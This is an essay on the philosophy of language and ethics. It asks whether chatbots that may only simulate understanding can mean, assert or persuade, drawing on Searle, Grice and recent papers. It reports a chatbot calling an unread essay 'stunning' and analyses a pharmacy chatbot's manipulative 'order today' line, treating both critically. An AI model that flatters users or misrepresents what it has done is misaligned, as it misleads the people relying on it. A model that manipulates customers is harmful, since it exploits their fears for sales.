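# Can a system that only simulates understanding persuade or inform people permissibly?

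## What would a system lack if it only simulated understanding?

A language model is a computer program trained on text to continue it, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models. People consult chatbots about illness, money, law and politics, and the answers change what some people believe and do. Many philosophers think a language model only simulates understanding, meaning that it produces the outputs that understanding would produce, without understanding them. Other philosophers and many engineers think this view is false or too simple. The dispute matters to ethics because the ordinary rules about influencing people (don't lie, give honest reasons, don't play on someone's fears) seem to presuppose a speaker who knows what the words mean.

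For example, a 58-year-old man might ask a chatbot on an online pharmacy's website whether to start taking the blood pressure drug his doctor has prescribed. During the conversation, the chatbot might give four replies. The first is a factual claim that, in large trials, people who took drugs of this type had fewer strokes than people who took a placebo. The second is an argument that he has good reason to start, because his last three readings average 158 over 96, his doctor told him she treats anything that stays above 140 over 90, and a month of eating less salt has not brought his readings down. The third is "I understand how frightening this is." The fourth is "Your children need you, so order today." In this example, the claim about trials is true and the argument is good. All four replies may make him more likely to take the drug.

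### How a language model produces an answer

When the patient presses "send", software splits his question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic determined by its weights, which are billions of stored numbers. The last layer produces, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "people who took drugs of this type had fewer", for example, "strokes" has a high probability and "umbrellas" a very low one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end. No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against the world, although builders can add code that runs a web search or opens a database and feeds the result back in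 as more text.

The weights come from training, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a pipeline. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across text that often runs to trillions of tokens, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each error to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor adviser because it may respond to a question with more questions. Engineers then finetune it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions followed by good responses. In preference tuning, people or other models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, can add written instructions that the patient never sees. So the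 sentence about how frightening it all is may have appeared because nurses and friends wrote sentences like it, raters liked warm answers, and the pharmacy asked for a caring tone.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, made the best-known argument that no process of this sort could amount to understanding. He aimed it at programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions this. Searle called the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful for studying the mind and that their seeming understanding is, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's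 *Chinese Room Argument*, "just as-if".

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by shape alone and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (general information, say about restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and to people outside, those answers are just as good as the Chinese ones. But when he answers in English he knows that "hamburger"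 refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle to write after which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses Searle's argument into two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system comes to understand Chinese by running it. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. Searle's explanation is that a program works on syntax, the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and that syntax alone never yields semantics, or meaning.

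Searle denies only that running a program could be enough for thinking, which is a narrower conclusion than people often take him to draw. He holds that brains are machines that think, and he accepts that an artefact which duplicated the brain's causal powers would think too. He regards it as an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could have those powers. His argument also doesn't depend on how Schank's programs worked. If the man in the room had the weights of a language model instead of the rulebook, and multiplied and added for as long as it took, he would still have learned no Chinese.

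According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. He is only one component of it, like the processor in a computer, along with the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still have no idea what the Chinese symbols mean.

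David Cole and Ned Block object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that memorising a system does not make the man identical with it; the result would be more like two persons in one head. Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's answers about himself. So if running the program does create an understanding mind, that mind is not his, and we can learn nothing about it from his ignorance of Chinese. This seems right, and it means that "nothing understands" does not follow from "the man does not understand". But it gives no positive reason to think that anything does understand, and Searle complained, with some justice, that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that something does.

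Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, defined by what typically causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. If understanding is like this, anything with the right internal organisation understands, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Searle replies that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding would understand. But an artificial heart is arguably a heart, made of different material. David Chalmers has proposed that a simulation of X is itself an X when being an X depends only on functional organisation. Wetness depends on more than that. The two sides disagree from the start about whether understanding does too, since Searle takes it to be a biological product, like milk. After more than four decades, philosophers have reached no consensus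 on whether his argument is sound.

### Where the dispute stands

For a functionalist, whether a fluent program understands depends on how it produces its results, so judging it requires examining its internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues collect findings from such research that support both sides. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board rather than the real one. Abdou and colleagues found that, in models trained only on text, the distances between representations of colour words match the pattern in human colour perception. Results like these are hard to reconcile with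 the idea that a model contains only word frequencies.

Other results show that such structure can be patchy. Vafa and colleagues studied models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, which predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from those predictions was full of impossible streets, and the models' performance collapsed when they introduced valid but unlikely detours. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a simple code to decipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. Newer systems that write out intermediate steps do much better at this task, though their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is as text. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found models that correctly define a rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it, in ways that no human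 who could define it would. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither "stochastic parrot", the phrase Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021, nor "full understander" fits the evidence, and that part of the disagreement is about words.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could gain some nontrivial understanding of language. Among philosophers, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued in 2025 that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, grants that the models have no minds or intentions but still counts them as participants in linguistic practice, because people can take up, challenge and build on their outputs.

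None of the experiments could change Searle's mind, because he granted perfect performance at the outset and his argument doesn't depend on how well a system scores. He also denied that a computer has even a low degree of understanding, writing that his own understanding of German was partial but the computer's was zero. A finding of "real but uneven" understanding carries weight only with people who already accept that the right organisation could constitute understanding. Those people have reason for caution too. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, recall how researchers in the 1970s persuaded themselves, largely from anecdotes, that apes had mastered sign language, and they warn against describing AI systems in mental terms that the evidence does not warrant. They are criticising research on scheming by AI systems, but anyone who reads a chatbot's "I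 understand" could make the same mistake. The claim that language models merely simulate understanding is therefore a serious hypothesis that nobody has established. One can still ask what would follow for the patient if it were true.

### Five things a speaker may lack

To work that out, one has to notice that "it merely simulates" runs several absences together.

The words might lack content, meaning that they might not be about strokes, blood pressure or anything else. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which has nothing to do with acting on purpose. Or the words might have content while the system lacks belief, so that nothing in it takes the claim about trials to be true. It might lack communicative intention, which is an intention to get the patient to believe or do something partly by having him recognise that very intention. It might have no feeling, so that it produces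 the sympathetic sentence without sympathy or concern. And it might lack answerability, so that the patient cannot fittingly demand reasons, a correction or redress from it.

Content, belief, feeling, communicative intention and accountability often occur without one another. The leaflet in a pill box has content but no beliefs. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" has feelings and gets her message across, but no one would credit her with elaborate intentions about other people recognizing her intentions, or hold her to her word. A nurse at the end of a long shift may tell her tenth patient that she understands how frightening this is, know what she is saying and mean to comfort him, but feel nothing. A pharmacy company has no feelings either, but the patient can still sue it.

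Leighton points out that a critic can easily slide from "it has no communicative intentions" to "it has no intentions", and from there to "its words are not about anything". Each step needs its own argument. Searle connects some of the five by arguing that original intentionality, the kind that minds have, must be at least potentially conscious. But he accepts that sentences have a derived intentionality, which comes from the people who interpret them. Whether derived intentionality is enough to give a chatbot's output meaning is a question for the theory of meaning.

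Correction can easily be mistaken for answerability. If the patient types that one of his readings was 138, not 158, the system may well apologize and give a new average. Leighton attributes this responsiveness to norms to language models, but distinguishes it from ownership of norms, where a speaker treats a claim as a commitment for which others can hold her to account. He finds no ownership in the models, though the corrected average is still useful to the patient.

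### What the four replies might be doing

The philosopher J. L. Austin divided speech into three basic kinds of act. A speaker performs a locutionary act when she utters words with a certain sense and reference. In uttering them she also performs an illocutionary act, such as asserting, warning, promising or advising, which is what philosophers usually mean by a speech act. She may also perform a perlocutionary act, which is to affect the hearer by uttering the words, for example by convincing or alarming him.

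If the sceptics are right, the chatbot may perform no act at any of these levels, but its output can still affect the hearer. Searle's simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, whereas a simulated warning can frighten the patient as much as a real one, and he may then order real pills. The comparison between simulated weather and simulated speech therefore fails here, and the ethical problem remains even if the chatbot understands nothing.

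On Paul Grice's 1957 account of speaker meaning, to mean something by an utterance, a person must intend her hearer to form a certain belief or respond in some other way. She must also intend him to recognise this intention, and to respond partly because he recognises it. Someone who yells "Fire!" because of a nervous tic may empty a theatre, but on this account she has meant nothing by it. A sceptic will say that a chatbot's sentences also lack these intentions, though they fit the occasion much better than the yell does.

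The remaining terms concern kinds of influence, and philosophers dispute the exact definition of most of them. To assert a claim is to put it forward as true in a way that lets others hold the speaker to account for it. Testimony is telling someone something so that he can learn it by taking the teller's word. If the claim about trials is either of these, its standing may depend on something about whoever makes it. Rational persuasion changes a person's mind by giving him reasons and evidence that he can assess. The argument from the blood-pressure readings appears to do this, since the patient can redo the sum and ring his doctor about the threshold. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think wrong. "Your children need you, so order today" looks like manipulation, because the children may be a reason to treat his blood pressure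 but are no reason to buy from this shop before midnight. Deception is causing someone to have false or worse beliefs, and on the traditional definition only someone who intends this can deceive. If the sceptics are right, "I understand how frightening this is" would be false, and whether it would also be deceptive depends on whether the traditional definition is correct.

People apply the word "permissible" to what agents do. They would call a blood-pressure cuff that reads too high faulty, but they wouldn't say it had done something forbidden. If a language model is not an agent in the relevant sense, then "May the chatbot tell him to order today?" has no answer as it stands. The sensible question is whether the pharmacy may use the chatbot to tell a frightened man to order today.

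Suppose the symbols that Searle hands out in his Chinese room steer a giant robot, which destroys much of Tokyo while he sits inside following his instructions, unaware of what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Searle is not guilty, because he is not the agent who caused the destruction, and offers the case as evidence that some other mind is at work in the robot. Somebody who doubts this could instead look for responsibility among the people who wrote the instruction books and those who switched the robot on.

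## Do words mean anything when nobody means them?

The chatbot's first reply to the patient seemed to claim that, in large trials, people who took drugs of this type had fewer strokes than people who took a placebo. If those words have no content, the reply is not true, and it would not have been false if the trials had come out the other way. Most users never doubt that a chatbot's sentences mean what they seem to mean, but some philosophers of language do, for reasons that have little to do with Searle's Chinese Room, which concerns whether the system understands. The question here is whether the system's words have their ordinary meaning even if it doesn't understand them.

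Linguistic meaning is what words mean by convention in a community. Speaker meaning, which Grice analysed, is what a person is trying to get across by using them. A tired father who says "put the milk in the oven" means the fridge, but his words mean the oven. The dispute is about whether a chatbot's words have linguistic meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by them.

### The argument from missing intentions

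In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. They reason that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models lack those intentions and beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so her listeners think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret it differently. They make the same point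 about pronouns and about words like "tall". In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could refer to either woman. Said of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by nature, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same string for different things. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker still has to follow one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about the back of a car in British English. The speaker needs some beliefs about what the expression means, an intention to express a particular proposition (a claim that can be true or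 false), and some idea of how others will take it. She can't make words mean whatever she likes, because she can't intend a reading that she has no reason to think her audience could recover.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the attitudes can be implicit. This is their answer to the worry that they ask too much of speakers, since small children speak well without having thoughts about conventions. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat". If the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, whether or not she could describe this intention. Allowing implicit attitudes makes the first premise easier to believe but the second harder to defend, since a language model then needs only internal states connected in the right way with its words to have such attitudes.

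They think the model lacks even those. Software splits text into tokens chosen for their frequency, not because they are units of meaning, and gives each token the same number whatever the token means. The network that processes these numbers could equally process amino acids or brain scans, and they doubt that anything in it records that the numbers stand for language. Training adjusts the network to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go with which. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she says the F train stops nearby because she remembers that it does. They say the model has no such memory, and because it chooses tokens partly by chance, it may give incompatible answers on different occasions.

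Some of this is weaker than it looks. "Bat" does enter the network as the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. But Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that the network then adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding text, and they cite evidence that the adjusted representations distinguish one sense of a word from another. The Othello network also makes it hard to maintain that predicting sequences yields only beliefs about sequences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue more generally that any set of numbers has many possible interpretations and nothing makes one of them correct. But the same is true of the firing of Sita's neurons. An obvious reply is that Sita has had dealings with bats, or with people who have. Some philosophers think a language model has also had dealings with such people.

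### Meaning from outside and from inside

According to semantic externalism, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's causal history. Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she has said something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen use a case like this to argue that, to refer to someone by name, a speaker only needs to have acquired the name from a community that uses it, and that language models can meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark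 isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Lucy implicitly defers to the website about who "Peano" refers to, but they say a model can't defer to anyone.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024, first published 2021) drop the requirement of intention. They think theories of meaning have centred too much on human beings. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the proposal, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of what a model has stored under "Peano" comes from Peano, however indirectly, the name in its output denotes him, even if much of the information is wrong.

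This account suggests that the model's reply to the patient has meaning. People had strokes, doctors recorded them, researchers ran trials and wrote them up, and the model learned from such texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the account fails when many things share a name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of "Muhammad", the account implies that a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. "Strokes" raises the same problem, because golfers and swimmers have strokes too. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the model stores the medical sense separately, and the findings about word senses give this some support. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that most effects don't represent their causes, and a complete externalist theory would have to explain why the model's words do.

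Stone and Stojnić report that, in later work, Cappelen and Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. If that's right, the second premise is false, and ChatGPT isn't merely simulating understanding.

Internalists look for meaning inside the system, in the role a concept plays in reasoning. On this view, someone means conjunction by "and" if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Perhaps a model's "and" has this role too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B can already be true or false, and the dispute is about whether a model's sentences can be. This reply seems right against anyone who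 thinks such a pattern is enough for meaning by itself, but it has less force against someone who combines the pattern with causal history.

### How meaningless output could inform

People learn a lot from chatbots' output, which is odd if that output is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. A reader named Sita can't help reading it. In effect she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if pressed she will agree that the trail means nothing. They call what she attributes to it "ersatz meaning". When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it produces a sentence about bats, he assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, since otherwise the sentence would be irrelevant and plainly false, and so he learns something true. They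 think he is right to choose the interpretation from which he can expect to learn most.

The ant was lucky, but chatbots produce apt sentences routinely. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant by the original, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier passes on meaning because it leaves the text more or less unchanged, whereas a language model is sensitive only to statistics. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, and the statistics had been the same, the model would have ended up with the same weights and output. That is probably true, but an externalist can accept it and say that the output would then have meant something else, because its history would have been different.

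On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the reply about trials makes no claim, because there is no fact about whether "trials" means clinical or criminal trials, or about which drugs "this type" refers to. The patient sensibly supplies these meanings himself, and may well end up with a true belief about strokes.

### Words that keep their meaning

Stone and Stojnić present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, it could be meaningful only if chatbots had communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third in their later work. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because they think even human speech can be meaningful without communicative intentions.

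Their evidence comes partly from mistakes. A quiz contestant who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "rats" and loses the point, because what she said was false. In another example, Dr. X wants Mary to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped at four, an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

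Stone and Stojnić argue that which word a speaker has used depends on how the speaker produced it. Psycholinguists describe a largely automatic process that activates related entries in a mental lexicon and selects the most active one. The causal history of that entry determines which word it is. For example, "racket" in the sporting sense goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" in the sense of noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also acquire words with such histories from texts and select among them. Once a model has produced an English word, that word has its established English meaning. They compare this with a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

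They also argue that rules of language settle what pronouns refer to. "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" strikes people as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". It does so even though Thatcher would make sense, and even if the speaker immediately explains that he meant Thatcher. This would be puzzling if his intention fixed the reference. Similar rules may fix what "this type" refers to in the reply to the patient. He has just asked about the drug his doctor prescribed, so that drug is the most prominent candidate. The reply would then make a true claim about drugs like his, even if nobody intended it to.

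Neither side's favourite examples settle the matter. Stone and Stojnić can agree that Sita said something false about the window, because the animal entry won in her lexicon. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the quiz contestant still intended to speak English and answer the question, and that this general intention gives a stray word its English meaning. A decisive case would involve no intentions at all. The ant's trail involves none, and most people would say it means nothing. But a language model arguably does something like selecting words from a stock it acquired from English speakers, and the ant didn't. This seems a good reason to treat the two differently, so Stone and Stojnić's position looks stronger, though it depends on a theory of words that many philosophers of language reject.

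A more modest argument reaches a similar conclusion. Austin's locutionary act includes a simpler act, the phatic act, of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, says that he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", as long as he was sensitive to the fact that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. His words would still be about a dog. If dust settled on the floor in the same shape, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the shape. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual linguistic meaning. He thinks sceptics start from the claim that the machine doesn't mean anything by its words and wrongly infer that the words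 don't mean anything.

Green was replying to Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), which argues that names in a model's output inherit their reference from the training text. Koch holds that the model's design does what intention does for a human speaker, since engineers build the model to go on using names as people have used them. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin wrote of uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". The cough is a poor counterexample, since coughing isn't sensitive to grammar. Koch may well be right about Austin, but whether or not the output counts as phatic, sensitivity to grammar probably isn't enough by itself to make something a word, because a Swahili noun has to come from Swahili. The causal histories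 that Koch and Stone and Stojnić describe would supply that connection to a language.

Green accepts that words alone don't always determine what a sentence means. "The metal is not warm enough" means one thing to someone keeping a plate of food warm and another to a blacksmith, and Green is content to let human readers fill in what the words leave open. On his view, "strokes" and "placebo" in the reply to the patient have their usual meanings, but the patient may have to decide how big a "large" trial is.

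### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with the sceptics that chatbot output is literally meaningless, but denies that people who treat it as meaningful must be deluded. Mallory argues that they are playing a game of make-believe, in the philosopher Kendall Walton's sense. In such a game, an object can serve as a prop, whose features determine what the players should imagine. For example, players should imagine a doll as a baby. A banana can serve as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. In the same way, text on a screen can make it part of the game that someone has asked a question or made a claim.

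Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as signs of delusional thinking. Mallory finds this hard to believe. If the secretary had thought the program understood her, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off. She was more like someone who cries at a death on stage and would rather not have a colleague watching.

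People also play such games to learn about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine Italy as a boot, and we learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way. We treat the marks on the display as an answer to our question, and because they reliably match the results of correct arithmetic, we gain knowledge. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they gain no such knowledge from it. Mallory calls the way chatbots inform people "quasi-testimony". Within the game somebody tells us something, and outside it we can learn that it is true, provided the system is reliable enough. On this view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a friend who hears it can still learn when to turn up.

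So the patient imagines that an adviser has told him about the trials, then uses that claim to make a real decision about pills. He has learned something if the system reliably reflects the medical evidence. But if it produces whatever sells pills, he is closer to the person with the Ouija board, even if the claim happens to be true.

Mallory argues for make-believe mainly by ruling out mass delusion. But if Green or Stone and Stojnić are right, the patient may simply understand what the English words mean. Make-believe plausibly describes a conversation with a pretend therapist, but it's a less natural fit for someone checking a sum, who doesn't seem to imagine anybody telling him anything. Mallory also accepts that some users are mistaken, such as people who argue online with a bot they believe is a person. A frightened man typing to a pharmacy's chatbot might also be mistaken in this way.

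### What difference it makes to the patient

The reply can affect the patient in the same way whichever view is correct. Suppose the trials had found no reduction in strokes. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the reply would be false. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, it would be neither true nor false, but he would have formed a false belief by interpreting it as any sensible reader would. On Mallory's, he would have taken a false claim from a game of make-believe and believed it about the real world. On all three views he is wrong about his medicine, and the pharmacy could have foreseen that he would rely on the reply, because it put the chatbot on its website for customers to use.

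Suppose ants outside the pharmacy leave a trail that looks like "Free blood pressure checks today". The pharmacist offers no free checks, but she notices that the trail is bringing people in, so she puts a fence around it to protect it. She couldn't excuse herself by saying that ants don't mean anything. If the chatbot doesn't mean anything by its words, that wouldn't by itself excuse the pharmacy for using it either, though it might affect whether we should say that the pharmacy published a false statement or caused a false belief in some other way.

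Even a meaningful, true sentence can be unacceptable. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. They also imagine a later system that could read and judge her work, and that found the essay stunning. They think the gushing would still be wrong, because flattery of this kind leads people to overrate the tool and use it compulsively. The sentence "Your children need you", in the chatbot's fourth reply to the patient, could also be meaningful and true.

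## Can such a system assert, be sincere or lie?

A sentence can have its ordinary meaning without anyone claiming that it is true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is about Chad and is true, but the speaker hasn't told anyone anything. So even if the chatbot's first reply to the patient is a meaningful English sentence about strokes, as Stone and Stojnić believe, it may not be an assertion. Whether it is one matters because someone who asserts something can be sincere or lie, and other people can demand that she defend what she said or take it back.

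### What turns saying into asserting

Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four families. These define an assertion as a saying that has certain causes, has certain effects, is governed by certain norms, or brings certain commitments. The theories require very different things of a speaker.

Suppose that whether an utterance is an assertion depends on its cause, and that to assert something is to express a belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so asserting something can't require believing it. The usual fix is to require only that the speaker be capable of belief. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and he put a machine's "assertions" in scare quotes for this reason. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it can't decide whether to say what it believes, so on this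 view it can't assert anything.

Theories in Grice's tradition build on his account of speaker meaning and focus on the effect the speaker intends. They require a lot of the speaker, who must have thoughts about her hearer's thoughts about her own thoughts.

Other philosophers compare assertion to a game with a constitutive rule, a rule that makes the game what it is. They disagree about whether the rule is to assert only what one knows, believes or has justification for, or only what is true. A footballer who commits a foul is still playing football, and someone who says what she doesn't know is still asserting. So even if a system without beliefs never knows anything, it might still be asserting and breaking the rule every time. But the rule has to apply to a speaker for her to assert, and some philosophers think it applies only to those who understand it or accept it on purpose.

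Finally, to assert a claim might be to commit oneself to it. Marsili (2024) points out that philosophers often combine two notions of commitment, being open to criticism if the claim proves false and having to defend it if challenged. When the patient asks for evidence, the chatbot will produce a list of trials, so it behaves like a speaker who has taken on the duty to defend. But Leighton's distinction between responding to norms and owning them suggests that producing a defence is different from owing one. It is even harder to see how anyone could fittingly blame the chatbot if the trials turned out not to exist.

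Cappelen and Dever make the same complaint about these theories as about theories of meaning, and they expect that philosophers who abstract from the human case will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever don't construct this notion, and that they would also have to show it was better than the existing ones. This objection is fair. We could easily define "assertion" so that chatbots qualify, but the definition wouldn't help the patient work out whether he can hold anyone to the claim about strokes.

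### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for assertion that don't mention belief. The system must produce outputs with a descriptive function, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to represent how things are. A thing's job here is an effect that helps explain why it exists or continues to exist. Butlin and Viebahn argue that the outputs of base models, which have had no fine-tuning, lack a descriptive function because training favours whatever text is likely to come next. If a base model receives the first half of an advertisement claiming that magnetic bracelets cure arthritis, the likely continuation is more false claims about magnets, and a model that produces them is working properly. But when engineers fine-tune a model for correctness, or for "groundedness"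 (support in reliable sources), its outputs may acquire the function of being true.

Not all fine-tuning does this. If raters reward warm answers, warmth becomes part of the outputs' function, and if a pharmacy tuned its chatbot on sales figures, the outputs' function would be to sell pills. The same sentence to a patient about strokes might then be an attempt at description in one company's chatbot and a sales pitch in another's.

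Butlin and Viebahn require that a speaker be open to sanction because they see assertion as a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne explain that, on this proposal, a speaker is open to sanction only if her hearers keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for her. People keep track of which chatbots make things up. Some models may count as sensitive to this, because human judgements of their answers shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn think current systems aren't open to sanction because losing credibility isn't bad for them.

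Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the point with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, but nobody would say that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system probably has interests only if it is conscious or cares about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

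A "penalty" in retraining only makes some outputs less likely, as recalibration does for the thermometer. Retraining can look like a sanction, especially when engineers talk of "rewards" and "penalties", but it isn't obvious that the model has lost anything. The patient usually can't retrain the model either. If he tells the chatbot that it's wrong, it may apologise, but its weights normally stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake with the next customer, whereas a human pharmacist would probably remember the embarrassment.

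Withdrawal seems a more serious penalty. If enough customers complain, the pharmacy may take the chatbot down. The pharmacy loses money, but whether the model loses anything depends again on whether it has interests. If engineers built a system that really cared about staying in use, withdrawal would be a sanction, and Butlin and Viebahn's argument would give no reason to deny that it could assert.

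One might doubt that a speaker must have something to lose in order to assert. A dying man who gossips about his neighbours is asserting things, though he won't suffer if everyone stops believing him tomorrow. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is the sort of being whom others can sanction, even if it's too late to do so. A limited company is a harder case. It isn't conscious, but it makes claims about its prices and loses customers who catch it lying. If it has interests only because its owners and staff do, one may ask why a chatbot can't have interests because the company does. The natural answer is that the company would then be asserting through the chatbot.

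### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think the case for chatbot assertion is stronger than its critics admit. A chatbot has the function of informing people, and it also seems to switch between kinds of speech, such as asking a question, giving a warning or telling a story. People judge the results accordingly. A lawyer who finds an invented court case in a chatbot's legal memo has grounds for complaint that he wouldn't have if he had asked for a short story. Unlike a thermometer or a recorded message, a chatbot also behaves as speakers do after they assert something. It explains its reasons, answers challenges, mostly avoids contradicting itself, and takes back a claim that someone shows to be wrong.

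Critics deny that chatbots can assert anything, because chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't think about other people's minds, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne reply that each of these things comes in degrees, and that the objections show only that chatbots partly lack them. People born blind partly grasp the concept of red, and a system trained on text might too.

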